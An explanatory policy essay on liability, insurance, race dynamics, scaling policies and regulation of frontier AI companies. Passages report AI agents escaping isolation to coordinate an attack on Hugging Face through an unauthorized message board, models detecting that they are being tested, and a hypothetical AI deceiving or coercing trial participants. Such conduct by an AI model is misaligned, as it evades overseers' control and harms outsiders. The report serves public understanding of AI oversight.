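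Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon passed easily, with net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars each. Smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere would probably have gone bankrupt. Anthropic, which Trout valued at about $60 billion, was a borderline case, since investors might have rescued it. OpenAI was worth $300 billion but was losing billions a year, so it too would have depended on investors. Elon Musk's xAI had a very rich owner. (SpaceX has since absorbed it.)

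By late 2026 Anthropic was much better able to pay. It sold about $81 billion of shares at its listing in November, according to the Associated Press. A $20 billion bill would be about 1% of its $1.75 trillion value, and Anthropic could pay it in cash if it kept most of the proceeds.

Anthropic's finances also have weak points. Fortune reported that the company had a net loss of $23.3 billion in the third quarter, although most of this was an accounting charge and the operating loss was only $567 million. The company had also promised to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. If it went bankrupt, its suppliers could claim compensation for broken contracts, and accident victims would generally have no priority over them. For example, if victims were owed $500 billion, suppliers were owed $400 billion, and only $100 billion was left, the victims would receive about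 11 cents for each dollar they were owed.

OpenAI still depends more on its investors' patience. The Next Web reported that it took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Its investors could probably cover a $20 billion bill, about half a year of such losses, if they still believed in the company after the accident.

The leading developers would therefore mostly pass Trout's test, but a catastrophe could cost far more than $20 billion. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2022 that Covid-19 would cost the world $13.8 trillion in lost output by 2024. If one of Anthropic's models helped someone start a pandemic that did $17.5 trillion of harm, the company's owners could lose at most its entire value, about a tenth of the harm. In the opening section's model, a firm that bears a tenth of the harm takes about 3.2 times the ideal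 risk.

The ratio of the risk a company would run to the ideal risk grows with the size of the disaster, because the company can't lose more than everything it has. For a disaster that did $175 trillion of harm, the company would run ten times the ideal risk.

Trout thinks overconfidence and the race for customers distort AI companies' decisions more than being judgment-proof does. He suspects that Sam Altman and Elon Musk wouldn't act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. This seems right for a loss of $20 billion, but even a perfectly rational company would have too little at stake if the loss were $20 trillion.

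### What insurers will cover

Insurance could make a company pay in advance for a disaster that it couldn't afford afterward. But insurers are currently trying to avoid AI risk. CSIS reports that more than 60 American insurance groups applied in 2026 to exclude AI from their standard policies, and that by April state regulators had approved over 80% of big insurers' requests. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover merely because a plaintiff mentioned AI in a complaint. Insurers don't have to use the exclusions they apply for, however, and AIG says it has no current plans to do so.

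Most older policies don't mention AI. Courts usually interpret an ambiguous policy in the customer's favor, so brokers expect these policies to pay for most AI accidents seen so far. But according to Trout, the policies almost certainly don't cover catastrophes caused by war-like acts, radiation or the failure of critical infrastructure. They also limit the payment for a single claim.

A few companies sell specialist AI insurance. CSIS reports that Armilla covers up to $25 million per customer and that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Trout's employer, covers up to $50 million. OpenAI reportedly has much more cover, up to $300 million for new AI risks, but that is only 1.5% of the $20 billion in Trout's test.

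The low limits make sense because a single AI fault could hit many customers at once. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 0.1% chance a year of losing $1 million because of AI. If the accidents are unrelated, the insurer can expect to pay about $10 million a year and will almost never pay more than $25 million. If all the customers use the same model and one fault would hit them all, the insurer usually pays nothing but has a 0.1% chance each year of owing $10 billion. The average cost is the same, but only a very rich insurer could survive the bad year. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists independent losses and a limit on the largest possible loss among six conditions for private insurance.

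The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think the worries are exaggerated. They note that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a specialist market to grow as it did for cyberattacks. CSIS replies that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature. (The nonprofit Fathom, which promotes the kind of independent verification that CSIS recommends, sponsored its report.)

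An uninsured frontier developer that pays for its own accidents has no moral hazard, but it also has no insurer to inspect it before it releases a model. Few companies will buy insurance against damages they don't expect a court to award. For this reason, the comments in the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) warn that insurance probably won't work unless companies can be held liable.

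### Charging for near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil wants courts to make AI companies pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens, because courts couldn't collect the money afterward. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he proposes adding punitive damages for this risk when an AI system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have done far more.

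In his example, an AI system running a trial of a risky drug deceives or coerces people into taking part. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary damages come to $10 million. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant receives another $20 million.

Weil gives a general formula for one plaintiff's punitive damages in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

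S = N × (C<sub>P</sub> / C<sub>T</sub>) × (E<sub>P</sub> / E<sub>A</sub>)

N is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate. C<sub>P</sub> is the plaintiff's ordinary damages, and C<sub>T</sub> is all the compensable harm the developer should have expected to cause. E<sub>P</sub> measures how much precautions against the plaintiff's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk, and E<sub>A</sub> is the average for all injuries. A plaintiff deceived by the AI system would therefore receive more than one harmed by an arithmetic mistake, if preventing deception does more to prevent a catastrophe.

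Because C<sub>T</sub> is expected harm, the $2 billion in the drug example is the right amount only if the near miss was certain to happen. If its chance was one in ten, the punitive damages would have to be $20 billion for the company to expect to pay $2 billion. If its chance was one in a hundred, they would have to be $200 billion, and many developers would be judgment-proof against the near miss too. Weil concedes that his proposal works badly if catastrophes are unlikely to come with a warning.

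The break-ins of 2026 look like the kind of warning he has in mind. Suppose a jury decided that OpenAI's testing had carried a 1-in-100,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster. If we treat the break-in as having been certain to happen, the punitive damages would be $100 million. CSIS reports that Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to improve the AI community's defenses, but it had no contract with OpenAI and little leverage, and OpenAI hadn't agreed.

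Another jury might put the chance at one in 10,000 or one in a million, which would change the damages to $1 billion or $10 million. Weil suggests that evaluators could estimate whether a model can cause each type of disaster and how likely it is to do so. He also points out that regulators need such estimates, at least implicitly, and must make them before anything goes wrong. That is fair, but a regulator can require a company to disconnect its tests from the internet without deciding exactly how dangerous they are.

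American courts would also resist. They normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which would be hard to prove after most AI accidents. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the ordinary damages, while in Weil's example they are 200 times as large. A legislature could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, but it could not remove the limit on the ratio, which comes from the Constitution.

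Weil would combine punitive damages with strict liability, under which developers pay for every accident their AI causes. A negligence rule only requires developers to adopt well-established precautions. Nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe, so Weil wants strict liability to give developers a financial reason to find better precautions.

### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear model

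Weil also suggests requiring developers to carry more insurance as their models become more dangerous. A developer could release a model only if an insurer would cover it or investors put up enough money to cover it themselves. Somebody with money at stake would then have to judge the risk before the release.

Trout, whose employer would benefit from a larger AI insurance market, prefers a narrower requirement. It would cover only catastrophes, and developers couldn't meet it by insuring themselves through a subsidiary. He hopes it would lead the main developers to form a mutual insurer, which they would own together. Each would help pay for the others' accidents, so they would have a reason to inspect one another. A single insurer also wouldn't lose customers to a more lenient competitor, and it could pay for safety research that helps all its members.

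Premiums alone would hardly affect a large developer's decisions. If a $20 billion loss has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, a fair annual premium is $20 million, and halving the risk would save the developer $10 million a year. Anthropic takes in that much revenue in less than an hour and a half. An insurer's power to refuse cover, and so prevent a release, would matter much more than its prices.

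Nuclear power has had a similar system since Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when private insurers wouldn't on their own cover the new plants. Each American plant now carries about $500 million in private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the reactors contribute to a shared fund of about $16 billion. The owners' liability ends there, and Congress decides whether to provide more.

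A July 2026 report by 37 people from insurers, AI companies and research groups outlines an AI version of the nuclear insurance system, with about $500 million of private cover and an industry fund in the low tens of billions. In describing the proposal, CSIS suggests that the federal government cover losses above those amounts. It says AI is harder to insure this way because the United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors, all at known sites, while a fault in an AI model could harm thousands of businesses at once. The law would have to define in advance what counts as a single AI catastrophe.

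Weil objects that the Price-Anderson Act is designed to compensate victims, not prevent accidents. He thinks that a limit on liability is tolerable for nuclear power because regulators know how to make a plant safe, but that nobody could write equivalent safety rules for the most capable AI. Kierans and colleagues also note that the limit does not reduce the actual risk.

The liability limit would weaken incentives most at the richest companies. Anthropic, valued at $1.75 trillion, might be able to pay a large part of the damages if it caused a $1 trillion disaster. If the law limited its liability to $20 billion, it would pay for 2% of the harm and, under the opening section's model, take about seven times the ideal risk. If five developers split the $20 billion equally, the one responsible would pay for 0.4% of the harm and take about 16 times the ideal risk.

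Congress could copy the nuclear industry's shared fund without its limit on liability, so that victims had a guaranteed source of money and the responsible company still owed the rest. Kierans and colleagues recommend borrowing another nuclear rule, which makes a plant's operator liable for harm caused by outsiders if the plant's security was inadequate. Under a similar rule, an AI company with weak safeguards could not escape responsibility just because a user committed the crime.

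### The objection from cyber insurance

Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, doubt that insurers would make AI much safer. They base their argument on cyber insurance, which has done little to reduce its customers' risk since it began in the 1990s.

Insurers lacked data on cyberattacks because companies weren't required to report most of them and preferred to keep them secret. Attackers also changed their methods, so old data quickly became a poor guide to future attacks. When ransomware claims surged in 2019 and 2020, insurers had to double or triple many customers' premiums.

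Cyber insurers struggled to tell careful customers from careless ones. They relied on questionnaires because a thorough inspection might have driven customers to a competitor. They mostly based premiums on a company's revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security saved little. Airline insurance apparently had the same weakness in 1990. Cyber insurers were also unsure which precautions worked. Lawyers sometimes discouraged investigators from recording which safeguards a hacked company had used, in case the information helped someone sue the company. Schwarcz and Wolff fear that AI insurers would likewise help their customers avoid liability without reducing the danger.

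In defense of cyber insurers, Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits them with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard, so that a stolen password alone isn't enough to break into an account. Schwarcz and Wolff acknowledge that many insurers require it but say insurers often lack good evidence about which security measures work best.

CSIS accepts most of the criticism but blames the lack of shared data and independent inspections. It says governments could arrange both for AI from the start. Schwarcz and Wolff agree about the data. They think insurers won't collect it by themselves, and they want incident reporting to be mandatory.

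Trout's mutual insurer would avoid some of the problems. It would have no competitors to undercut it, and with only a few members, it could afford to have engineers inspect them instead of relying on questionnaires. But it still couldn't learn from past AI catastrophes, because there haven't been any, and its members might agree to be lenient with one another. A mutual insurer seems more promising than ordinary competing insurers, though nobody has tried one for AI. Trout expects that developers wouldn't form one without legal pressure.

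Even a perfect system of liability and insurance would not make AI companies pay for some of the harm they cause by influencing one another. Weil gives the example of a company that publishes a powerful model, which helps Chinese developers catch up and leads OpenAI to rush out something dangerous. Victims could sue OpenAI, but no court would make the first company pay for speeding up the race.

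## Does competition between AI companies raise or lower safety?

Airlines and AI companies both face fierce competition, but an airline that loses a passenger today can win the same passenger back next month, and every airline on the route has to meet the same minimum safety standard. (Aircraft makers have more at stake in each contest, which helps explain why Boeing hurried to compete with the Airbus A320neo.) Frontier AI companies have no shared safety standard nearly as strict. Many of their leaders also expect whoever first builds much more powerful AI to gain an enormous and perhaps permanent advantage.

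Trout points out that such beliefs, true or not, affect how companies behave. Investors evidently shared some of these beliefs in 2025, when they valued OpenAI at about 75 times its latest annual revenue.

Being first has advantages. Askell and colleagues mention trade secrets, customers who find it inconvenient to switch, and early access to scarce chips, data and researchers. But latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies find that they often do better. The race may also never end. If AI companies keep competing to stay slightly ahead, they still have a reason to hurry, but losing one round matters less.

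### How a race makes everyone less safe

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race with a finish line, in which n teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the losers' precautions.

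Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, and that all of them choose the same s. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains εse/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster, which costs it ε/n. The two effects balance when

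s = μ / (en)

The Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice, is at the safety level s given by the formula, capped at 1. Unless this cap applies, doubling either the number of teams or their enmity halves the level of safety.

The paper also solves the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Its formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2, so that differences in capability can be up to twice as large as what a team gains by dropping all its precautions:

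| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know how capable they are. A team that knows it is weak also knows that it can win only by taking risks. When everyone's capability is public, a leader that is ahead of the second team by Δ chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, so it is careful when it is far ahead but takes more risks when the race is close. Frontier AI looks more like this case than one in which teams don't know their capabilities, since companies publish their models' benchmark results and the leaders seem to be close together.

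(More teams don't always mean more danger. When capability matters much more than risk-taking and teams know only their own, extra teams can slightly lower the risk, because a weak and reckless team is less likely to win.)

Enmity doesn't have to involve hatred. It is the loss from a rival's success as a fraction of the loss from a disaster, so money can produce it too. Suppose a company would be worth $2 trillion if it won, $1 trillion if a rival won and nothing after a disaster. Then e is 0.5. If losing would leave it with only $200 billion, e rises to 0.9, and in the top row the chance of disaster with five teams rises from 20% to 56%. Leaders who think the race is decisive therefore have a reason to take more risk, even if they have nothing against their rivals. (Some do. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* describes a long feud between the two companies, which also raced each other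 to list their shares.)

In the model, teams take too much risk even though each would suffer fully from a disaster, so this danger is separate from harm to outsiders. Courts could lower e by making a disaster cost the company more, unless the company is already judgment-proof.

The percentages aren't forecasts, because nobody can measure μ or e. The model leaves out customers and regulators, and in it only the winner can cause a disaster. But several companies can run dangerous AI systems at the same time. If five companies each had an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster would be 4.9%, and the most careful company could do little about the risk from the other four.

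### Why don't drug makers race to the bottom?

Drug makers also profit from reaching the market early, but they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, self-regulation, lawsuits and customers together make established industries pay for more of the harm they cause, which raises the "bottom" to a level that regulators and consumers mostly accept. They also allow for other explanations. One is that trying to lead may not be the best strategy in such races, in which case AI companies might not race to the bottom either.

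Regulation stops a drug company from getting a drug on sale sooner by skipping a required trial, because the company can't sell the drug without approval. Companies therefore compete to complete the trials. In the race model, a rule that nobody may build an AI with s below 0.9 would limit the chance of disaster to 10%, however many teams took part and however much they disliked each other. To enforce that rule, a regulator would have to measure s for an AI model, which is much harder than checking whether a drug company has completed a trial.

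Such a rule could still let companies compete on price and on how useful their models are, as airlines compete on fares and schedules.

### What competition pays for

Customers have reason to reward AI companies for preventing frequent, everyday mistakes, so Trout expects competition to lead to a lot of work on them. A company that stopped its models from hallucinating, or presenting invented facts as true, could sell them for important work such as a bank's core activities.

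He doesn't expect competition to lead companies to fund much work on rare, extreme failures. A company that halves the chance of a catastrophe has little to show its customers, and the benefit may come long after the next funding round. For a startup that is losing money, falling behind its rivals may be a more immediate threat than a disaster that will probably never happen. Rivals can also use the results of basic safety research without paying for it.

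Trout gives three kinds of evidence. Companies have reportedly rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or finished them only after releasing the model. OpenAI disbanded its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future AI systems more capable than people. And in a survey of machine learning researchers, 70% said that the field should give safety research more or much more priority. When the question also listed work on biased AI as an example of safety research, about the same share said "more" or "much more", but fewer chose "much more". He concludes that extreme risks are especially neglected.

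The survey is the weakest of the three because it measures what researchers think the field should do, and some of them may not have considered bias a safety problem. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute makes nearly the opposite complaint about Anthropic, which she says has focused too much on possible catastrophes and too little on harm from current AI, such as ordinary chatbot errors. Both criticisms could be right, because a company can talk about catastrophes more than its rivals do and still spend too little on preventing them.

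Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that competition has improved alignment, meaning how reliably models behave as people intend. His main evidence comes from Petri, an automated auditor that puts a model through realistic conversations designed to bring out deception, sabotage, flattery and other bad behavior. A second model then scores the results. Scores for models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI improved substantially during 2025. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, said that for the first time the company had "an alignment metric to hill-climb on", meaning engineers could change a model, measure whether its behavior had improved, and try again.

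This is good evidence that alignment can improve while companies compete, but weaker evidence that competition caused the improvement. Rinehart notes that xAI is "a different story altogether", although it competes for the same customers. The companies that improved may have cared more about safety to begin with, or had more customers who did.

Petri can also improve only the behavior it brings out. Like a buyer's own tests, an audit can miss rare failures, and models often detect that they are being tested. Rinehart acknowledges that nobody can guarantee the trend will hold as models become more capable. The 2026 break-ins by several companies' models became known a few months after he wrote.

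Trout and Rinehart therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because typical behavior can improve while the worst possible failure gets worse. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that the companies' executives say more powerful models seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time, but the consequences can be more severe when they don't. If failures become half as frequent but three times as harmful, the expected harm rises by 50%.

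### Promises that depend on rivals

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This implied that it would pause if necessary. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that 11 other companies had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026. Rivals can therefore copy one another's safety practices as well as their shortcuts.

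The promise always had an exception. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless rival. The second broadened this to any rival about to reach one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

OpenAI added a similar clause to its framework in April 2025, under which it might adjust its requirements if another company released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism at the time. If OpenAI keeps to these conditions, it can loosen its requirements only to a limited extent, but it decides for itself whether it has met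 them.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the implied promise to pause. One of its executives said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that if careful companies paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do.

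Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but changed the starting point for future ones. Its old policy started with strong safeguards that Anthropic could weaken if its rivals didn't have any. Now it starts with weaker requirements and strengthens them if its rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. For example, security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing a model used to be required at higher levels of capability, and is now only a recommendation for the industry.

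The policy describes three situations in which rivals' behavior affects what Anthropic must do:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
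| All competitors with such models can make strong arguments that they have contained the risk | To match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The first promise is close to what Armstrong and colleagues predict for a leader whose capability everyone knows. Such a leader can be careful without losing the race only while it is far enough ahead. The model predicts the most danger when the race is close and one rival is careless. Neither of the first two promises applies in that case, but Anthropic says it might pause anyway.

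The policy also says that the situation it warns about, in which one company pauses while careless ones continue, "has not yet arisen". Anthropic gave up the promise because it expected that situation to arise. Such an expectation can start a race to the bottom even if no company has yet cut back on safety.

Williams and Freund were unhappy with Anthropic's policy change at first but came to see it more positively. They already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they think an honest policy is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. The new policy requires regular public reports on risk. But Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything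 in return.

### Testing, pauses and spending

Companies' promises are better documented than their actions. The Decoder noted reports in 2025 that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Companies have automated part of the testing, so a shorter review isn't necessarily worse, but automation can't explain why some tests reportedly finished after release.

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their evaluations after the break-ins, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). Nolan reports that they also took steps to pause training during their investigations. This is evidence against the simplest version of the race model, in which competition prevents companies from ever pausing. But the pauses were temporary, and OpenAI told reporters that on August 28 it had begun training a model significantly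 more powerful than Astra, its most capable public model.

Anthropic also had to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline worldwide in June. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that the White House used its national security authority to force the withdrawal. The withdrawal therefore shows little about what Anthropic would have done under competitive pressure alone.

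Spending would be a better test than promises, because a company that cares about extreme risks should keep funding work on them when money or computing power is short. Trout cites an estimate that OpenAI spent over $5 billion on research and development in 2024, more than its revenue, but the estimate doesn't show how much went to safety. Any breakdown would be debatable, since the same work often makes a model both safer and more useful. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised a minimum staff or budget for its safety goals. This would have been fairly cheap and wouldn't have depended on what rivals did.

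### What employees say

Jacob Coxon worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic for about three years in total, and resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months there. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff hadn't fully absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first", believing that any other winner would be less responsible.

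He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still owned shares in OpenAI, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he expected it to do so later because companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners". He thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped justify pushing ahead, which is roughly what enmity means in the race model.

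Two senior colleagues publicly agreed with much of what he wrote. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and wasn't clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

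An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had long been open about AI's benefits and risks and was building models with strong safeguards, according to ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*. The company had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Just before the resignation, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that racing toward self-improving AI was risky. He favored both voluntary slowdowns and binding rules for every company.

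(Coxon wasn't the first to leave. Mrinank Sharma had left Anthropic in February with a letter saying that the world was in danger, Il Sole 24 Ore reports.)

These statements are strong evidence that people inside the companies feel pressure to race, since several of them said so even though it disadvantaged them or their employer. The statements are weaker evidence that this pressure has already made a particular model less safe, and Coxon's own account of Anthropic is evidence against that.

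### One company's disaster

AI companies may share a reputation, as airlines do. Nuclear power shows how much one accident can damage a shared reputation. In 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. According to Trout, the backlash from the public and regulators hurt profits across the American nuclear industry and slowed its expansion. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years, and opponents of nuclear power gained strength as far away as Germany and Switzerland.

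This gives companies a reason to police one another. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practices, mostly through peer pressure. The institute once got a plant owner's top executives fired by leaking damaging information to the federal regulator. The industry's mutual insurer requires operators to join the institute and uses its inspections to help set premiums. Trout thinks this self-regulation has been unusually effective, partly because the government could always step in.

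Companies can also protect a shared reputation by hiding problems. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, embarrassing details about both began to come out. Other plant owners pressed the two companies to settle, and they did.

The same shared reputation also tempts each company to rely on the others' care. Suppose a disaster at one AI company would cost each of five companies $100 billion in lost business, and that one of them can reduce the chance of such a disaster by 0.1 percentage points for $150 million. The precaution is worth $500 million to the five together but only $100 million to the company that would pay for it. Unless the others contribute or do the same in return, it won't buy the precaution. (The $500 million doesn't include any harm to the public.)

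So far, joint action among AI companies is easier to see than free-riding, but most of it consists of documents and requests. The leading developers have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Trout thinks has a very long way to go before it resembles the nuclear institute. In July 2026, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Willison (2026). The signatories, who included Pachocki and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI helped to shape the wording and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said pacing development was "in everyone's interest".

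The signers acknowledged that no company could realistically slow down alone, so the statement doesn't commit any of them to doing so. Signing it requires little of a company and might only be good publicity. But a company that hoped to profit from its rivals' restraint would have little reason to ask for rules that also restrained it. Companies that agreed to slow down together could also run into antitrust law, which is another reason to ask a government for rules.

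xAI comes closest to a free-rider, since its models apparently didn't share in the improvement Rinehart describes. But ChatGPT and Gemini kept gaining users during the scandals over xAI's chatbot, Grok. Either customers can tell the companies apart or they didn't care enough to leave, and in both cases the other companies had little financial reason to make xAI behave.

Nuclear operators had a financial reason to cooperate on safety well before they acted on it. Their shared accident fund dates from 1975, but they didn't set up their safety institute until after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

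## Does AI have an equivalent of aviation's regulators and crash investigators?

AI companies that worry about a race have asked governments for rules that would bind their rivals too. Airlines already operate under such rules, and public bodies enforce them, investigate crashes and collect reports of near misses. Frontier AI has a partial version of most of these arrangements, though many of them depend on the companies' consent:

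| Function | US aviation | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before use | The FAA certifies each aircraft design and each airline | Neither the US nor the EU requires a license. The EU requires companies to assess and reduce risks themselves |
| Independent investigation | The National Transportation Safety Board can demand evidence, and publishes its findings | No permanent investigator. OpenAI let outsiders examine one incident |
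| Confidential reporting of near misses | NASA collects reports and can't punish anyone | Channels for whistleblowers, but no program for honest mistakes |
| Shared data | Airlines pool flight data, and crash reports are public | Companies exchange some information, but nobody publishes comparable failure rates |
| Power to ground a product | The FAA can ground a type of aircraft immediately | The EU can order a model off its market. The White House has forced one withdrawal on national security grounds |

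### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act comes closest to aviation regulation. It puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Kierans and colleagues explain that the Act presumes a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Providers of these models must act against risks such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

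These duties have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission couldn't enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now evaluate a model before release, restrict access to it, and fine the provider up to 3% of its global revenue or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The higher amount applies, so the maximum fine for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, roughly OpenAI's current rate, would be $1.5 billion. The FAA's fines, by comparison, averaged about $25,000.

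Still, an AI company doesn't need a certificate from Brussels before it releases a model. The Commission has to decide to look.

(A 2026 amendment, the AI Omnibus, delayed a different part of the Act, which covers AI in sensitive uses such as hiring and policing. Some of those rules now start in December 2027 and others in August 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of these systems and that the delay only bought Brussels time.)

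California's frontier AI law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report the most serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, far less than the EU could fine the same company. New York's law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

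Federal politicians have tried to override state laws like these. A 2025 budget bill included a ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove it. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for a federal law to replace them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so California's law still applied when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but the attack fell below the law's reporting threshold.

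The UK AI Security Institute tests models before release, but only because companies agree to provide them. It has no legal power to demand a model or delay its release.

### Who investigates an AI accident?

After a plane crash, the National Transportation Safety Board can examine the wreckage, interview the crew and publish the cause without the airline's permission. Its recommendations aren't binding, but the FAA has to answer them.

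The nearest AI counterpart to a crash investigation so far is METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. About 700 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another coordinated the attack through a shared message board that OpenAI hadn't authorized, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days on site at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

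OpenAI published its own report too. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought it left most of the important questions unanswered and contained little reflection on the company's decisions or safety culture. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the outside report far more revealing. That difference is what you would expect from aviation, where airlines once kept the causes of their own crashes secret. But OpenAI could have refused to let the investigators in, and their investigation took six days, while a crash investigation usually takes a year or more.

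Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post.

### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

The incidents of 2026 led both companies to give more outsiders access. In October, Anthropic opened its offices and internal tools to six METR employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also mentions a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

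Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions only in categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*.

Outside reviewers with deep access to an AI company can publish disagreements that the company's own report would be less likely to include. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

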